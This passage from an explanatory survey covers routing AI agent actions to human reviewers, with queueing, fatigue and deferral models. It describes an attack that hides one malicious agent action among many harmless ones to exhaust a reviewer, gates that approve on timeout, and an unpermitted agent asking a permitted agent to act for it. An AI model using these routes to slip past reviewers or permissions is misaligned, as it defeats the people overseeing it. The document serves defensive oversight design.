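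2. A second model estimates the chance that a particular analyst would judge the case correctly, using the details of the case and the analyst's identity.
3. A solver assigns the whole batch to the analysts and the classifier within everyone's capacity.

The second model covers the whole team and, unlike Verma and colleagues' router, needs only one analyst's answer for each past case. It still needs a record of which answers were right. The analysts' capacities are used only in the third step, so the company doesn't have to retrain anything when someone takes a day off. Alves and colleagues also train the classifier on all cases, including those that analysts usually handle, so that it still works when the analysts are away.

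They tested the method on a public dataset of a million bank account applications. The applications were synthetic but modelled on real ones, and 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the routers divided the alerts among nine simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and on the alert model's score, which is more realistic than simulating an expert who is perfect in some categories and guesses in the rest. The training data included about 2,900 past decisions per analyst.

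In the main cost setting, a missed fraud cost 1 and a false alarm 0.057. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts when the alert model flagged 5% or 15% of legitimate applications:

| How the alerts were decided | 5% flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Best analyst with time left | 3.63 | 3.55 |
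| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

With the larger set of alerts, giving each case to the best analyst who still had time was no better than assigning cases at random. Mistakes cost 10% less under DeCCaF than under that greedy rule. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% in the cost of mistakes across six combinations of alert rate and costs.

The solver may not explain all of the improvement, because the models also differed: the greedy rule used a separate model for each analyst, whereas DeCCaF used one for the whole team. DeCCaF also did no better than random assignment in the setting with the fewest alerts and the smallest penalty for false alarms, where its estimates of who would be right were worse than chance. The experiment gave about a tenth of the alerts to the classifier and to each analyst, so it doesn't show how much of the work people should do.

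The solver may give the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, so Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging their performance on those.

### Waiting times near full capacity

Agents don't propose actions in tidy batches. When actions arrive at random, a reviewer can have a long queue even though there is enough time in the day for all of them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory for the average wait before a review starts:

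wait = *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2 × average review time

*u* is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. *v* measures how much review times vary, and is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 if their standard deviation equals their average. With five-minute reviews and *v* equal to 1, the average waits are:

| Share of time taken up | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
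| Average wait | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 45 minutes | 95 minutes |

A reviewer who is idle for a tenth of the day may have little room for more work. Going from 90% to 95% busy would more than double the time requests wait for review, and agents that send requests in bursts would lengthen the wait further.

Missed errors also use up reviewing time when they have to be repaired later. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but 15% of tasks come back and need more than two hours of extra work on average. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42, because the few long repairs delay the tasks queued behind them.

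Their model also predicts how a sensible reviewer would respond to a long queue. Each extra minute on one task delays all the others, so the reviewer should check a task only if the chance of an error is above

(cost of delaying the other tasks) ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

The cost of delay in this formula is another shadow price. As the queue grows, the reviewer lets more tasks through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. In a worked example, risky tasks became more common, which lengthened the queue and raised the threshold for checking a task from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer's checks became looser as the work became more dangerous. This result comes from a mathematical model without data on real reviewers, but it shows that a reviewer can approve tasks in a way that looks careless without being lazy or bored.

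### Using the queue as a price

A router can take the queue into account before it sends an action to a reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social networks, which have far more posts than moderators can read. According to figures it cites, Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

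In their model, a machine immediately keeps or removes each post. The system can also put the post in a queue for a person, who may reverse the decision. Their algorithm, BACID, adds a post to the queue if

*β* × (expected loss if the machine's decision stands) ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

where *β* is a fixed weight that converts losses into queue places. Suppose *β* is 0.1, and an unreviewed video causes an expected loss of 60 while an unreviewed text post causes 20. The system then queues a new video if six or fewer videos are waiting, and a new text post if two or fewer text posts are waiting. The length of the queue acts as the shadow price, so nobody has to calculate one. When a reviewer becomes free, they take the oldest post from the kind with the longest queue, after an adjustment for how quickly people can review each kind.

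Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with two extreme policies in an example where people can review only half of the posts. Leaving every post to the machine wastes the reviewers' time. Sending every post to people makes the queue grow without limit, so most posts stop attracting readers before anyone reviews them. In the worst case, the excess loss from either policy grows in proportion to how long posts stay relevant. The guaranteed limit on BACID's excess loss grows only with the square root of that time, so it rises about tenfold when posts stay relevant 100 times longer.

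A fixed threshold on the machine's confidence has no such guarantee, because it doesn't adjust to the queue or to changes in staffing. It would send the same kinds of action to the database engineer on a quiet Tuesday and during an outage.

The rule would need a different measure of delay at an approval gate. While a post waits for review, the machine's decision is already in force and may be doing harm. An agent action has no effect while the gate holds it, but the agent may be unable to continue, so a company would measure the loss from stalled work. It would also have to allow for reviewers' mistakes, since Lykouris and Weng assume that a person who reviews a post always learns the truth.

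### Deferring less as the backlog grows

KL-PBD, the algorithm in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (October 2026), also looks ahead. Before it sends a case to an expert, it calculates how much that case would add to future waiting. It defers when

cautious estimate of the machine's accuracy < 1 − *M* ÷ (cost of a wrong answer)

*M* is the full cost of adding one more case to the queue, including the expert's fee and the expected delay to later cases. *M* grows with the backlog, so the system becomes less willing to defer cases to an expert. In the paper's experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. When experts finish a case in 35% of rounds, the system never defers a case if it estimates that the machine has more than a 69% chance of being right. If a backlog raised *M* to 0.50, that limit would fall to 50%.

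The system groups cases by the machine's confidence and keeps an accuracy estimate for each group. It can check the machine's answer only after an expert has reviewed the case, so each estimate starts at zero. As results come in, the estimate becomes the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with them. If 100,000 cases are planned, a group in which the machine got 90 of 100 reviewed answers right would have an estimate of about 68%. With 900 right out of 1,000, the estimate would be about 84%. New kinds of case therefore go to experts more often at first, unless the queue is too long.

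The researchers tested KL-PBD on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions, using two small language models from the Qwen family. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed was taken as its confidence. The researchers judged KL-PBD by its regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best rule available to someone who already knew the model's accuracy in each group.

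A less cautious variant, KL-PBD+, had the lowest regret for all six combinations of question set and model. A simpler rule that treated agreement as accuracy was competitive with KL-PBD on the mathematics questions. On the medical questions, where the larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed, that rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+. KL-PBD and KL-PBD+ generally did much better than rules that ignored the queue when experts were slow, and were competitive with them when reviews were immediate.

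KL-PBD assumes that experts are always right, which makes deferral look better than it is. Suppose the machine has a 0.65 chance of being right and *M* is 0.30. A perfect expert would raise that chance by 0.35, which is more than *M*, so the system defers. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would raise it by only 0.15, so the machine should decide. The algorithm also treats the experts as one pool, so it can determine when to ask for a review but not whom to ask.

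### Reviewers who tire

The testers in Anthropic's study rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which suggests that people's reviews get worse over time. A queue-aware rule still doesn't account for this. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a router, FALCON, that counts how many cases a person has already reviewed.

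They describe a person's accuracy with a curve in two parts. During a short warm-up, accuracy after *n* cases is

start + (peak − start) × (*n* ÷ cases needed to reach the peak)²

After the peak it becomes

floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(*k* × (*n* − *m*)))

where *m* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* sets how steep it is. One of their example settings has a start of 90%, a peak of 100% and a floor of 70%. Applied to a session of 100 cases, it gives:

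| Cases already reviewed | 0 | 5 | 20 | 38 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 96% | 85% | 73% | 70% |

A router that accounts for this curve should save the reviewer for cases the machine handles poorly, because every easy case reviewed brings the decline closer. FALCON learns to do this by trial and error in simulated sessions. The researchers set limits on the share of cases that people may review. Whenever the router exceeds the upper limit, training raises a per-review penalty, which is again a shadow price.

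Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four routers that assume a person's accuracy stays constant, using four image datasets. They averaged each router's accuracy over every possible split of work between machine and person. FALCON led the best alternative by 3.0 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three datasets. Its lead was larger when people tired faster. When each router trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test, FALCON's lead on CIFAR-100 was 0.8 points for people who hardly tired, 3.8 for normal fatigue and 5.0 for people whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases.

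These tests used simulated people, whose errors depended on fatigue but not on the difficulty of the image. Another test used the decline measured in real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls in mammogram reading fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON again did best, though the individual answers were still simulated.

The model also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that reviewers don't recover until the next session. At an approval gate, reading a long database script probably tires a reviewer more than approving a small payment, and a coffee break may help them recover. Reviewers can also get better or worse for reasons unrelated to workload, which the curve doesn't include.

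### 125 agent actions and one tired reviewer

Turan's guard escalated almost everything when the calculation assumed a perfect reviewer. Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires, using 125 actions by coding agents. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Turan deliberately chose many hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. A language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, and the guard escalated actions that scored at or above a threshold.

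In the simulation, the reviewer catches every danger up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer catches only one in five of the dangers among the last 60.

Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the least danger through:

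| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The guard allows too many dangerous actions by itself when less than the best share of actions goes to human review, but sending more than that share tires the reviewer, and more dangerous actions get through.

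An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a review capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions if the guard escalates 88% of routine actions. If the guard escalates 26% of them, the success rate stays at zero until there are about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time against either guard.

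Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. The percentages could be quite different for real people. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, so Turan regards the amounts of danger let through as lower limits. The labels were also one person's judgement. Three reviewer personas played by a language model agreed only moderately on the same actions, and their majority matched Turan's labels 74% of the time.

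The simulation is more useful as a warning against relying on one reviewer than as a guide to what share of actions to escalate. Under the same assumptions, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could review 25 actions apiece and catch every danger, even if the guard escalated everything. Real reviewers would still miss some dangers, particularly outside their own fields, but spreading the work would keep each reviewer at a workload where they are most reliable.

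### Slowing the agents down

The queue-based methods respond to a backlog by letting the machine decide more. A company can instead tell its agents to stop for an hour, whereas a social network has little choice because it can't tell its users to stop posting.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. If the load exceeds this limit, the system must slow the flow of requests, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. To spot overload early, the organisation tracks signs such as queue age, approvals per hour, time spent on each request and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

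The company should pause an action when a later review would save more than the delay costs. On the busy morning with 16 risky database changes, the engineer runs out of time for four, which would then go to the automated check. Holding each of the four until the afternoon would save 0.80 in expected losses, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. This helps only if the engineer has spare time in the afternoon. If agents propose more risky changes every day than the engineer can review, the queue will keep growing until the company runs fewer agents, trains a second reviewer or improves the check.

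A company also needs its own estimate of how many reviews a person can do well, since neither fatigue model gives one. It can plant dangerous test actions and compare how often reviewers catch them early and late in a session. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, it would need about 80 planted actions early in sessions and 80 late. At one a day, a single reviewer would need about 160 working days, so most companies would have to pool results from several reviewers and start with a cautious limit on reviews per person.

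## Reviewers who change, and routers that see only part of the results

A router that learns as it works gets data about a reviewer only from the actions it sends to that reviewer. After a few unlucky cases, it may stop sending that reviewer actions and so never correct its low estimate of their skill. It also can't detect improvement in a reviewer it no longer uses.

Approval gates make the problem worse. A rejected action never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm, and a wrongly approved action may go unnoticed until something breaks.

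### Three unlucky cases

Suppose the invented company hires a second database engineer, who catches 80% of dangerous changes, as the first one does. The router sends the newcomer some changes, three of which are dangerous. The newcomer catches only one, so their measured catch rate is 33%. The automated check catches 60%, so the router uses the check instead of the newcomer whenever the first engineer is busy. The newcomer gets no more changes to review, so the estimate never moves from 33%.

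A reviewer who catches 80% of dangers has about a 10% chance of missing at least two of the first three. A company that hired ten engineers this good should expect to wrongly judge one of them unreliable from those early results.

The router tends to correct its overestimates of weak reviewers. A reviewer who catches only 45% of dangerous changes has a 9% chance of catching the first three and so looking better than they are. The router then keeps sending them changes, and its estimate falls as they miss dangerous ones. The errors that last are therefore mostly underestimates of good reviewers.

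### Optimistic bounds and random cases

One repair is to judge each reviewer by the highest catch rate that is reasonably consistent with their results. A simple version of this optimistic bound is

upper bound = measured catch rate + √(1.5 ÷ number of dangerous cases reviewed)

For any fixed number of cases, the true catch rate exceeds this bound at most 5% of the time. After the newcomer catches one of the first three dangerous cases, their bound is above 100%, so the router keeps consulting them. If they catch 14 of the next 17, their measured rate rises to 75%. A weak reviewer who kept catching one in three would have a bound of 69% after 12 dangerous cases, just below the 70% that makes a reviewer worth consulting. KL-PBD, the queue-aware algorithm, gets a similar effect by starting with a low estimate of the machine's accuracy.

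Waiting this long can be expensive. If 5% of changes are dangerous, it takes about 240 changes to produce 12 dangerous ones. The weak reviewer would miss eight of the 12, while the check would miss about five. If the company loses 100 for each missed danger, finding out that one person is unsuitable would cost it about 320 more than using the check.

Another fix is to choose at random occasionally. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that usually takes the option with the highest score but picks at random from all available options in a small share of cases. In the version analysed, this share is 1 divided by the cube root of the number of cases so far, up to a maximum of one half. It is 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth. Rarely chosen reviewers produce few results, so each result counts for more in training.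 A result that the router had a 2% chance of getting counts 50 times.

A company should not copy this rule unchanged, because the random choice ignores the stakes and the options include the machine's own answers. If a gate can approve, block or ask one of three reviewers, and it chooses at random for 10% of actions, it would approve 2% of all actions at random, however dangerous they were.

The company could make random choices only when asking a reviewer about actions it can easily undo, such as changes to a test copy of a database. If a missed danger there cost 2 instead of 100, the weak reviewer's extra misses would cost about 6 instead of 320. The 240 reviews would still take time worth 120. Twelve planted cases would supply the same number of dangerous examples without any harm, and would cost 6 plus the work of writing them.

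A reviewer's results on low-stakes actions may not carry over to high-stakes ones. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. To learn how someone handles high-stakes actions, the company can have them judge live ones separately, while only the assigned reviewer's decision takes effect.

### Change within a day

Exploration isn't enough if reviewers change after the router has measured them, and Mou and colleagues argue that they do. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of cancer-free images they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The same drop at a gate would raise the false-rejection rate from about 17% to 28%.

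The study is weaker evidence that people tire than those two figures suggest. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020), the radiologists read 60 test cases in two-hour slots at annual conferences. Specificity was back at 81% in the mid-afternoon, and the researchers ruled out fatigue within the sessions as an explanation. The figures also appear to compare different radiologists at different times, so they may not show how any one person changes. The share of cancers that the radiologists found did not vary significantly with the time of day.

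*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance...?* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study of real screening, found change in the other direction. It analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. Between the 10th and the 150th examination in a sitting, the estimated share of cancers that a radiologist flagged fell from 88.6% to 85.9%, specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, and the median time per examination fell from 35 seconds to 23. The study included only cancers that at least one of two readers had flagged, so the true detection rates were probably lower.

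A single accuracy figure wouldn't show this difference. If 5% of actions are dangerous and we use the invented company's losses, the conference radiologists' extra false alarms would add about 0.21 to the average loss per action. The Norwegian radiologists' extra misses would add 0.14, and their fewer false alarms would reduce it by 0.02. A router should track catch rates and false-rejection rates separately, because a reviewer can get worse at one while getting better at the other.

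### A router that uses recent results

Mou and colleagues built two routers for an expert whose accuracy changes. The simpler one learns a separate deferral score for each position in a session, from the first case to the fiftieth. The history-based one uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next. For each new case, it takes in the case details and whether the expert was right on the most recent deferred case with a known result.

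Both apply the usual rule but use the expert's current reliability instead of an average. This helps only when the expert goes from better than the machine to worse, or back. If the database engineer's catch rate varied between 75% and 85% during the day, it would always be better to consult the engineer than the check, so tracking the variation wouldn't change any decision.

For the main test, Mou and colleagues took accuracy curves from three people who had each labelled 200 small photographs, and simulated experts who followed those curves. The table shows how often the combined system was right:

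| Router | Expert who collapsed late in the session | Expert with a brief lapse | Expert who declined, then partly recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| History-based | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| History-based, results every ten cases | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| History-based, no results | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

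The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. These three were unusual, since only 18 of the 2,571 people who labelled the photographs became more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session.

The chest X-ray test also used unusually large changes in accuracy. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of a working week from a study of radiologists' reports and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists. The resulting changes were too small to affect the deferral decision, so the team amplified them. The new routers then did clearly better than the one that ignored time, but they might offer no benefit when radiologists' accuracy varies by ordinary amounts.

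### Late and missing results

The last rows of the table show that the history-based router gained little from the results it was supposed to learn from, because it had already learned in training when each expert would get worse, and the test followed the same curve. For the expert whose performance collapsed, current results added 0.36 percentage points. That benefit fell to 0.15 points when results arrived every ten cases, but only to 0.27 when 30% of them were wrong and to 0.25 when three-quarters were missing. Old results are more harmful than occasional errors because they describe a reviewer who has since changed.

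Results were more useful when the expert departed from the expected pattern. They added 0.20 to 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop lasting five cases.

The history-based router could also perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions. Mou and colleagues extended sessions from 50 cases to 60 and lowered one expert's accuracy by ten points for the extra cases. On those cases, the history-based router was 1.6 points less accurate than the router that ignored time. The simpler router, which reused its score for the fiftieth position, did better than the router that ignored time in every version of this test.

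Results would take much longer to arrive at an approval gate. If a reviewer approves deleting a column that only a monthly report uses, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. A router at the gate would therefore depend mostly on patterns such as time of day, which the company can learn only from a long record of past reviews. Only planted cases would give results immediately.

Selective feedback is also a problem here, because once the router classifies a reviewer as tired, it sends them less work and is then unlikely to detect their recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring to a reviewer just to collect results. At a gate, a planted case after lunch would provide such a result without risking a real action.

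### Reviewers who join and leave

A router must also cope with reviewers who go on holiday or work different shifts. Dang and colleagues give the router a list of available experts with each case. The router chooses only among them and leaves everyone else out of that round of training, so no one is penalized for being absent.

The test used 100,000 news stories in four categories. Three simulated experts each knew two categories and guessed at the rest. Their availability varied at random, and the categories each expert knew gradually changed. The system became more accurate over the run, and the experts were usually right on the stories the router sent them.

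A test using real people's labels for photographs was less demanding, because the experts were always available and their knowledge stayed fixed. The researchers also added errors to give each expert different strengths. The system was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a rule that sent a photograph to a random expert whenever the machine's confidence was below 50%. But the system sent about 95% of the photographs to an expert, compared with 55% for the simple rule, and few companies have enough reviewing time for that.

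Dang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far their router's average loss can exceed that of the best fixed rule of the kind it can learn. Under their assumptions, the limit halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. A gate that handles 10,000 actions a year would need seven more years to halve the limit it reached after the first year, so most companies would do better to start with planted cases than to wait for live results.

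The router has no results for a reviewer who has just joined. According to Mou and colleagues, *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with meta-learning, which trains the router on many experts so that it learns how to adapt to one it has never seen. At a company with enough past reviewers, such a router might learn that people who overlook one kind of deletion usually overlook related kinds. A newcomer's first few answers would then reveal more than a catch rate calculated from those answers alone.

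Three employees are too few to learn such patterns from. A small company can use a pooled estimate instead, as with planted cases, and start a newcomer at the average for people doing similar work.

### Correcting a reviewer's answer

Some reviewers make predictable mistakes, and a system can correct those instead of avoiding the reviewer. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study this for numerical predictions. The system calculates

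final answer = expert's answer + correction

The size of the correction depends on how far the expert's answer is from the machine's. Suppose the machine predicts that a database change will lock a table for 20 minutes, and the database engineer says 45. If the engineer's estimates are usually 10 minutes too high when they differ this much from the machine's, the system uses 35.

The system must decide whether to pay for an expert's answer before seeing it, and it fixes the rule for correcting the answer at the same time. Early on it has seen too few answers to correct them well, so a useful expert can look bad. If it stops asking, it gets no more answers to learn from and the correction never improves. Montreuil and colleagues prevent this with a score for each expert:

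score = expected loss without asking − expected loss with the best correction − fee + bonus for uncertainty

The system consults the expert with the highest score if that score is above zero. The bonus works like the optimistic bound for the new engineer. The system gives less weight to results from kinds of cases it has little data on, so that unfinished corrections don't distort the estimates.

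On four streams of data, the method had a lower average cost than seven others that used experts' answers unchanged. Its cost was about 7% lower than that of the best of them on weather data from Jena, and 2–3% lower on the other three streams. Most of this reduction probably came from the corrections, because a more standard router given the same corrections did as well on three of the streams. All the experts were simulated or were trained models.

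The method assumes that the system learns the true outcome of every case, including those on which it asked nobody, and that asking an expert doesn't change that outcome. The second assumption holds for weather forecasts, but both fail at an approval gate, where a reviewer's rejection stops the action.

Corrections also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. Suppose the finance officer rejects a payment, but the system approves it because this officer has often rejected similar payments needlessly. If the payment is fraudulent, it makes no sense to blame the officer, who tried to stop it. Yet the log would correctly show that a person reviewed the payment. Whoever adopted the correction rule, in Ghanem's terms the accountable owner, should be responsible, and the log should keep both the officer's original decision and the final one.

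The safest use of corrections at a gate is to make decisions stricter. The system could hold an action that a reviewer approved if that reviewer often misses similar dangers. It should never turn a rejection into an approval by itself, since that would take away the reviewer's authority to stop an action. If a rejection seems needless, the system can ask a second qualified person.

### Change over months

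Changes in a reviewer's performance within a day tend to repeat, so a router can learn their pattern. A reviewer's skill may also rise or fall over many months, which makes old results misleading.

Suppose the database engineer's catch rate falls from 80% by two percentage points a month. After five months it is 70%, the level at which the engineer is barely worth consulting. If the company plants one dangerous change each working day, the average catch rate would be about 73% over the last three months and about 78% over the last year. The three-month average is closer to the current rate but has a standard error of about five points, compared with less than three for the one-year average.

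Forgetting old results also makes routing worse when nothing has changed. In Montreuil and colleagues' comparison, two methods that start afresh when they detect a change had higher costs on all four data streams than a similar method that kept everything. On two of the streams the experts were models that never changed, so there was little reason to forget.

A company often knows when a reviewer's record has become less reliable, such as after a long absence, a move to another team or a major update to the agent. It can then give old results less weight and plant extra test cases until the new estimate settles. The updated agent may make different mistakes, so a reviewer's catch rate can fall even if their skill stays the same.

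### How overseeing agents may erode skill

Reviewing agents could itself cause a slow decline in the reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer".

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, people get less practice at it, but they still have to step in when the machine fails, often in the rare and difficult cases that need the most skill. A database engineer who once wrote 20 changes a week and now approves an agent's changes may gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot a bad one. Someone who starts the job after the agent is already in use may never acquire that knowledge.

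Mitchell and colleagues add that poor reviewing could make the agents worse. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review even less likely.

The argument is plausible, but this is a position paper with no new experiment, and the evidence for its central claim is indirect. It cites research on lost skills, weaker critical thinking and over-reliance among people who use automation or AI, and developers' accounts of losing touch with code they have to review. It also cites early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure a reviewer's catch rate. Showing that overseeing agents erodes skill would require following reviewers over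 time.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results, but are asked to authorise an agent's actions within a long plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These points show that adapting may be harder, but not that people will fail to adapt.

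A large company could test the claim by randomly assigning some reviewers to regular practice without AI. It would give all reviewers the same planted cases, also without AI, at the start and after a year. If performance worsened more among the reviewers without practice, that would be much better evidence than reviewers' own accounts.

### Practice, rotation and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies. Reviewers would regularly do the underlying work without AI. For example, a database engineer might write some changes by hand each week. Reviewers would also rotate between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, and take compulsory breaks. Organisations would plant known errors in agents' output, and a reviewer who missed one could be given a break, rotated or retrained.

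The paper doesn't test these remedies or say how much practice is enough. Unaided practice is the most direct response to lost skill, while breaks mainly help with tiredness. Rotation could help with both, but only if people move between jobs they can do. For example, a finance officer who spent a month approving database changes would have more varied work but would miss 90% of the dangerous changes.

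Mitchell and colleagues call monitoring reviewers this closely a form of workplace surveillance, and warn that people may start working to score well on the measure. Mou and colleagues recommend using records of an expert's correctness only to decide when to defer. Using those records to choose who needs retraining conflicts with that recommendation, so a company should agree with its reviewers beforehand on how it will use the results.

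### Today's best expert and tomorrow's

Sending every hard action to the best current expert worsens the loss of skill among the other reviewers. They see only easy cases or none, so they don't improve, which gives even more reason to route actions away from them. This can look like good routing until the expert resigns. Hajari and colleagues found a similar problem in code review, where choosing reviewers by ownership concentrated knowledge in a few people.

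Suppose the invented company has 10,000 database changes a year and a deputy who catches 65% of the dangerous ones. With practice, the deputy could reach the senior engineer's 80%. If the senior engineer left, finding a replacement would take three months. Over those months, a trained deputy would save 0.50 per change compared with the automated check, or 1,250 in total. An untrained deputy would save nothing, because their reviews cost more than the check's decisions.

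The company could provide the practice in several ways:

| How the deputy practises | Cost | Worthwhile if the chance of the senior engineer leaving is above |
|---|---|---|
| Decides 1,000 live changes in the senior engineer's place | 750 in extra missed dangers | 60% |
| Judges 1,000 live changes while the senior engineer decides | 500 in reviewing time | 40% |
| Judges 200 past changes with known answers | 100 in reviewing time | 8% |

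The comparison assumes that the kinds of practice work equally well, which nobody has measured. Live changes are more realistic, but only about 50 of the 1,000 would be dangerous. A set of 200 past changes could include 100 dangerous ones, and the deputy would immediately learn the right answer to each. The deputy should judge these past changes without the agent's explanation or the automated check's result, so that the exercise also counts as unaided practice.

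A router that minimises today's losses will never choose any of these options, because their benefits come later. The company has to set aside hours for them itself and exclude those hours from the capacity available for live reviews. It can start the deputy on past cases, then let them decide low-stakes changes, and send them dangerous changes only when their catch rate on planted cases justifies it.

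## How risky actions reach the wrong reviewer

Suppose an agent at the invented company proposes a database command that lets a contractor read the payroll tables. A router that sorts actions by the tool they use sends the command to the database engineer. But the command is risky because of who gets access, and the company has measured that the database engineer catches only 40% of dangerous access grants, compared with 85% for the security engineer.

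This is a routing failure, in which a risky action reaches a reviewer who is unqualified, overloaded or conflicted, or reaches nobody. It can happen at any step from proposal to decision:

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes an action | The action is harmful only in combination with others, which different people review |
| The router classifies it | The router picks the wrong kind of action or too low a risk tier |
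| The router looks for a reviewer | Nobody at the company can judge this kind of action |
| The router sends the request | The qualified person is away or has no time left |
| Someone else chooses the reviewer | The requester picks a lenient approver |
| The request waits | The time limit expires and the gate approves the action |

Some actions skip most of these steps because a person approved something similar earlier. AWS calls these standing approvals persistent trust grants. If a grant covers every future action of one type, no person reviews any of those actions. AWS advises limiting each grant to a specific command, set of inputs or resource. For high-risk actions, it advises either disallowing these grants or requiring fresh approval at set intervals.

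The router can also misjudge an action because of who appears to be asking. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes this problem in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government. An agent that lacks permission for an action asks a second agent that has permission, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. A router that looks only at the second agent may see a routine request from a trusted source. The institute recommends narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another, and checking authority again at every sensitive action. The router also can't tell whose request it is handling if several employees' agents share an account, so it may ask the person who made the request to approve it.

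### What two small leaks cost

If 10% of access grants go to the database engineer by mistake, the company's catch rate for dangerous grants is

0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 40% = 80.5%

If 5% of all the grants then time out and the gate approves them, the rate falls to 0.95 × 80.5%, or 76.5%.

That is still above the automated check's 70%, but with the losses used earlier and a 5% share of dangerous actions, a human review has to beat the check by 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. The security engineer alone beats it by 15 points. With both leaks, the lead falls to 6.5 points and the expected loss is about 1.74 per grant, compared with 1.60 for the check. The company would do better to let the check decide every grant, even though its security engineer is better than the check.

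The calculation assumes that the leaks affect safe and dangerous grants equally. Dangerous ones may leak more, because unusual requests are harder to classify.

### Facebook's shortage of Burmese speakers

Better routing can't make up for a shortage of qualified people. Facebook's moderation in Myanmar is a well-documented example. Moderating posts is similar to reviewing agent actions, since reviewers face a long queue in which some items are dangerous and need specific knowledge to judge.

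According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese in 2014, a contractor in Dublin, and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million active users in the country. Other posts from Myanmar went to reviewers in Manila who worked in English. One of them recalled that when they couldn't read a post that might be hate speech, they would say "I don't know the language" and leave Facebook to solve the problem. They were right to decline, but that helps only if the post then reaches someone who can read it.

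The reviewers were also short of time. Former reviewers told Reuters that they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, which allows at most about 29 seconds each in an eight-hour shift. Facebook said it set no quota and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed. Software was a poor substitute for people who knew the language. Facebook's translation feature translated a post that called for killing every member of a minority as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar", although the company said it used a different system to detect hate speech.

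Many dangerous Facebook posts in Myanmar probably never reached a reviewer. The form for reporting them was at first in English. Su (2018) wrote for Facebook in *Update on Myanmar* that users reported little Burmese content, partly because of problems with the reporting tools and the display of Burmese text.

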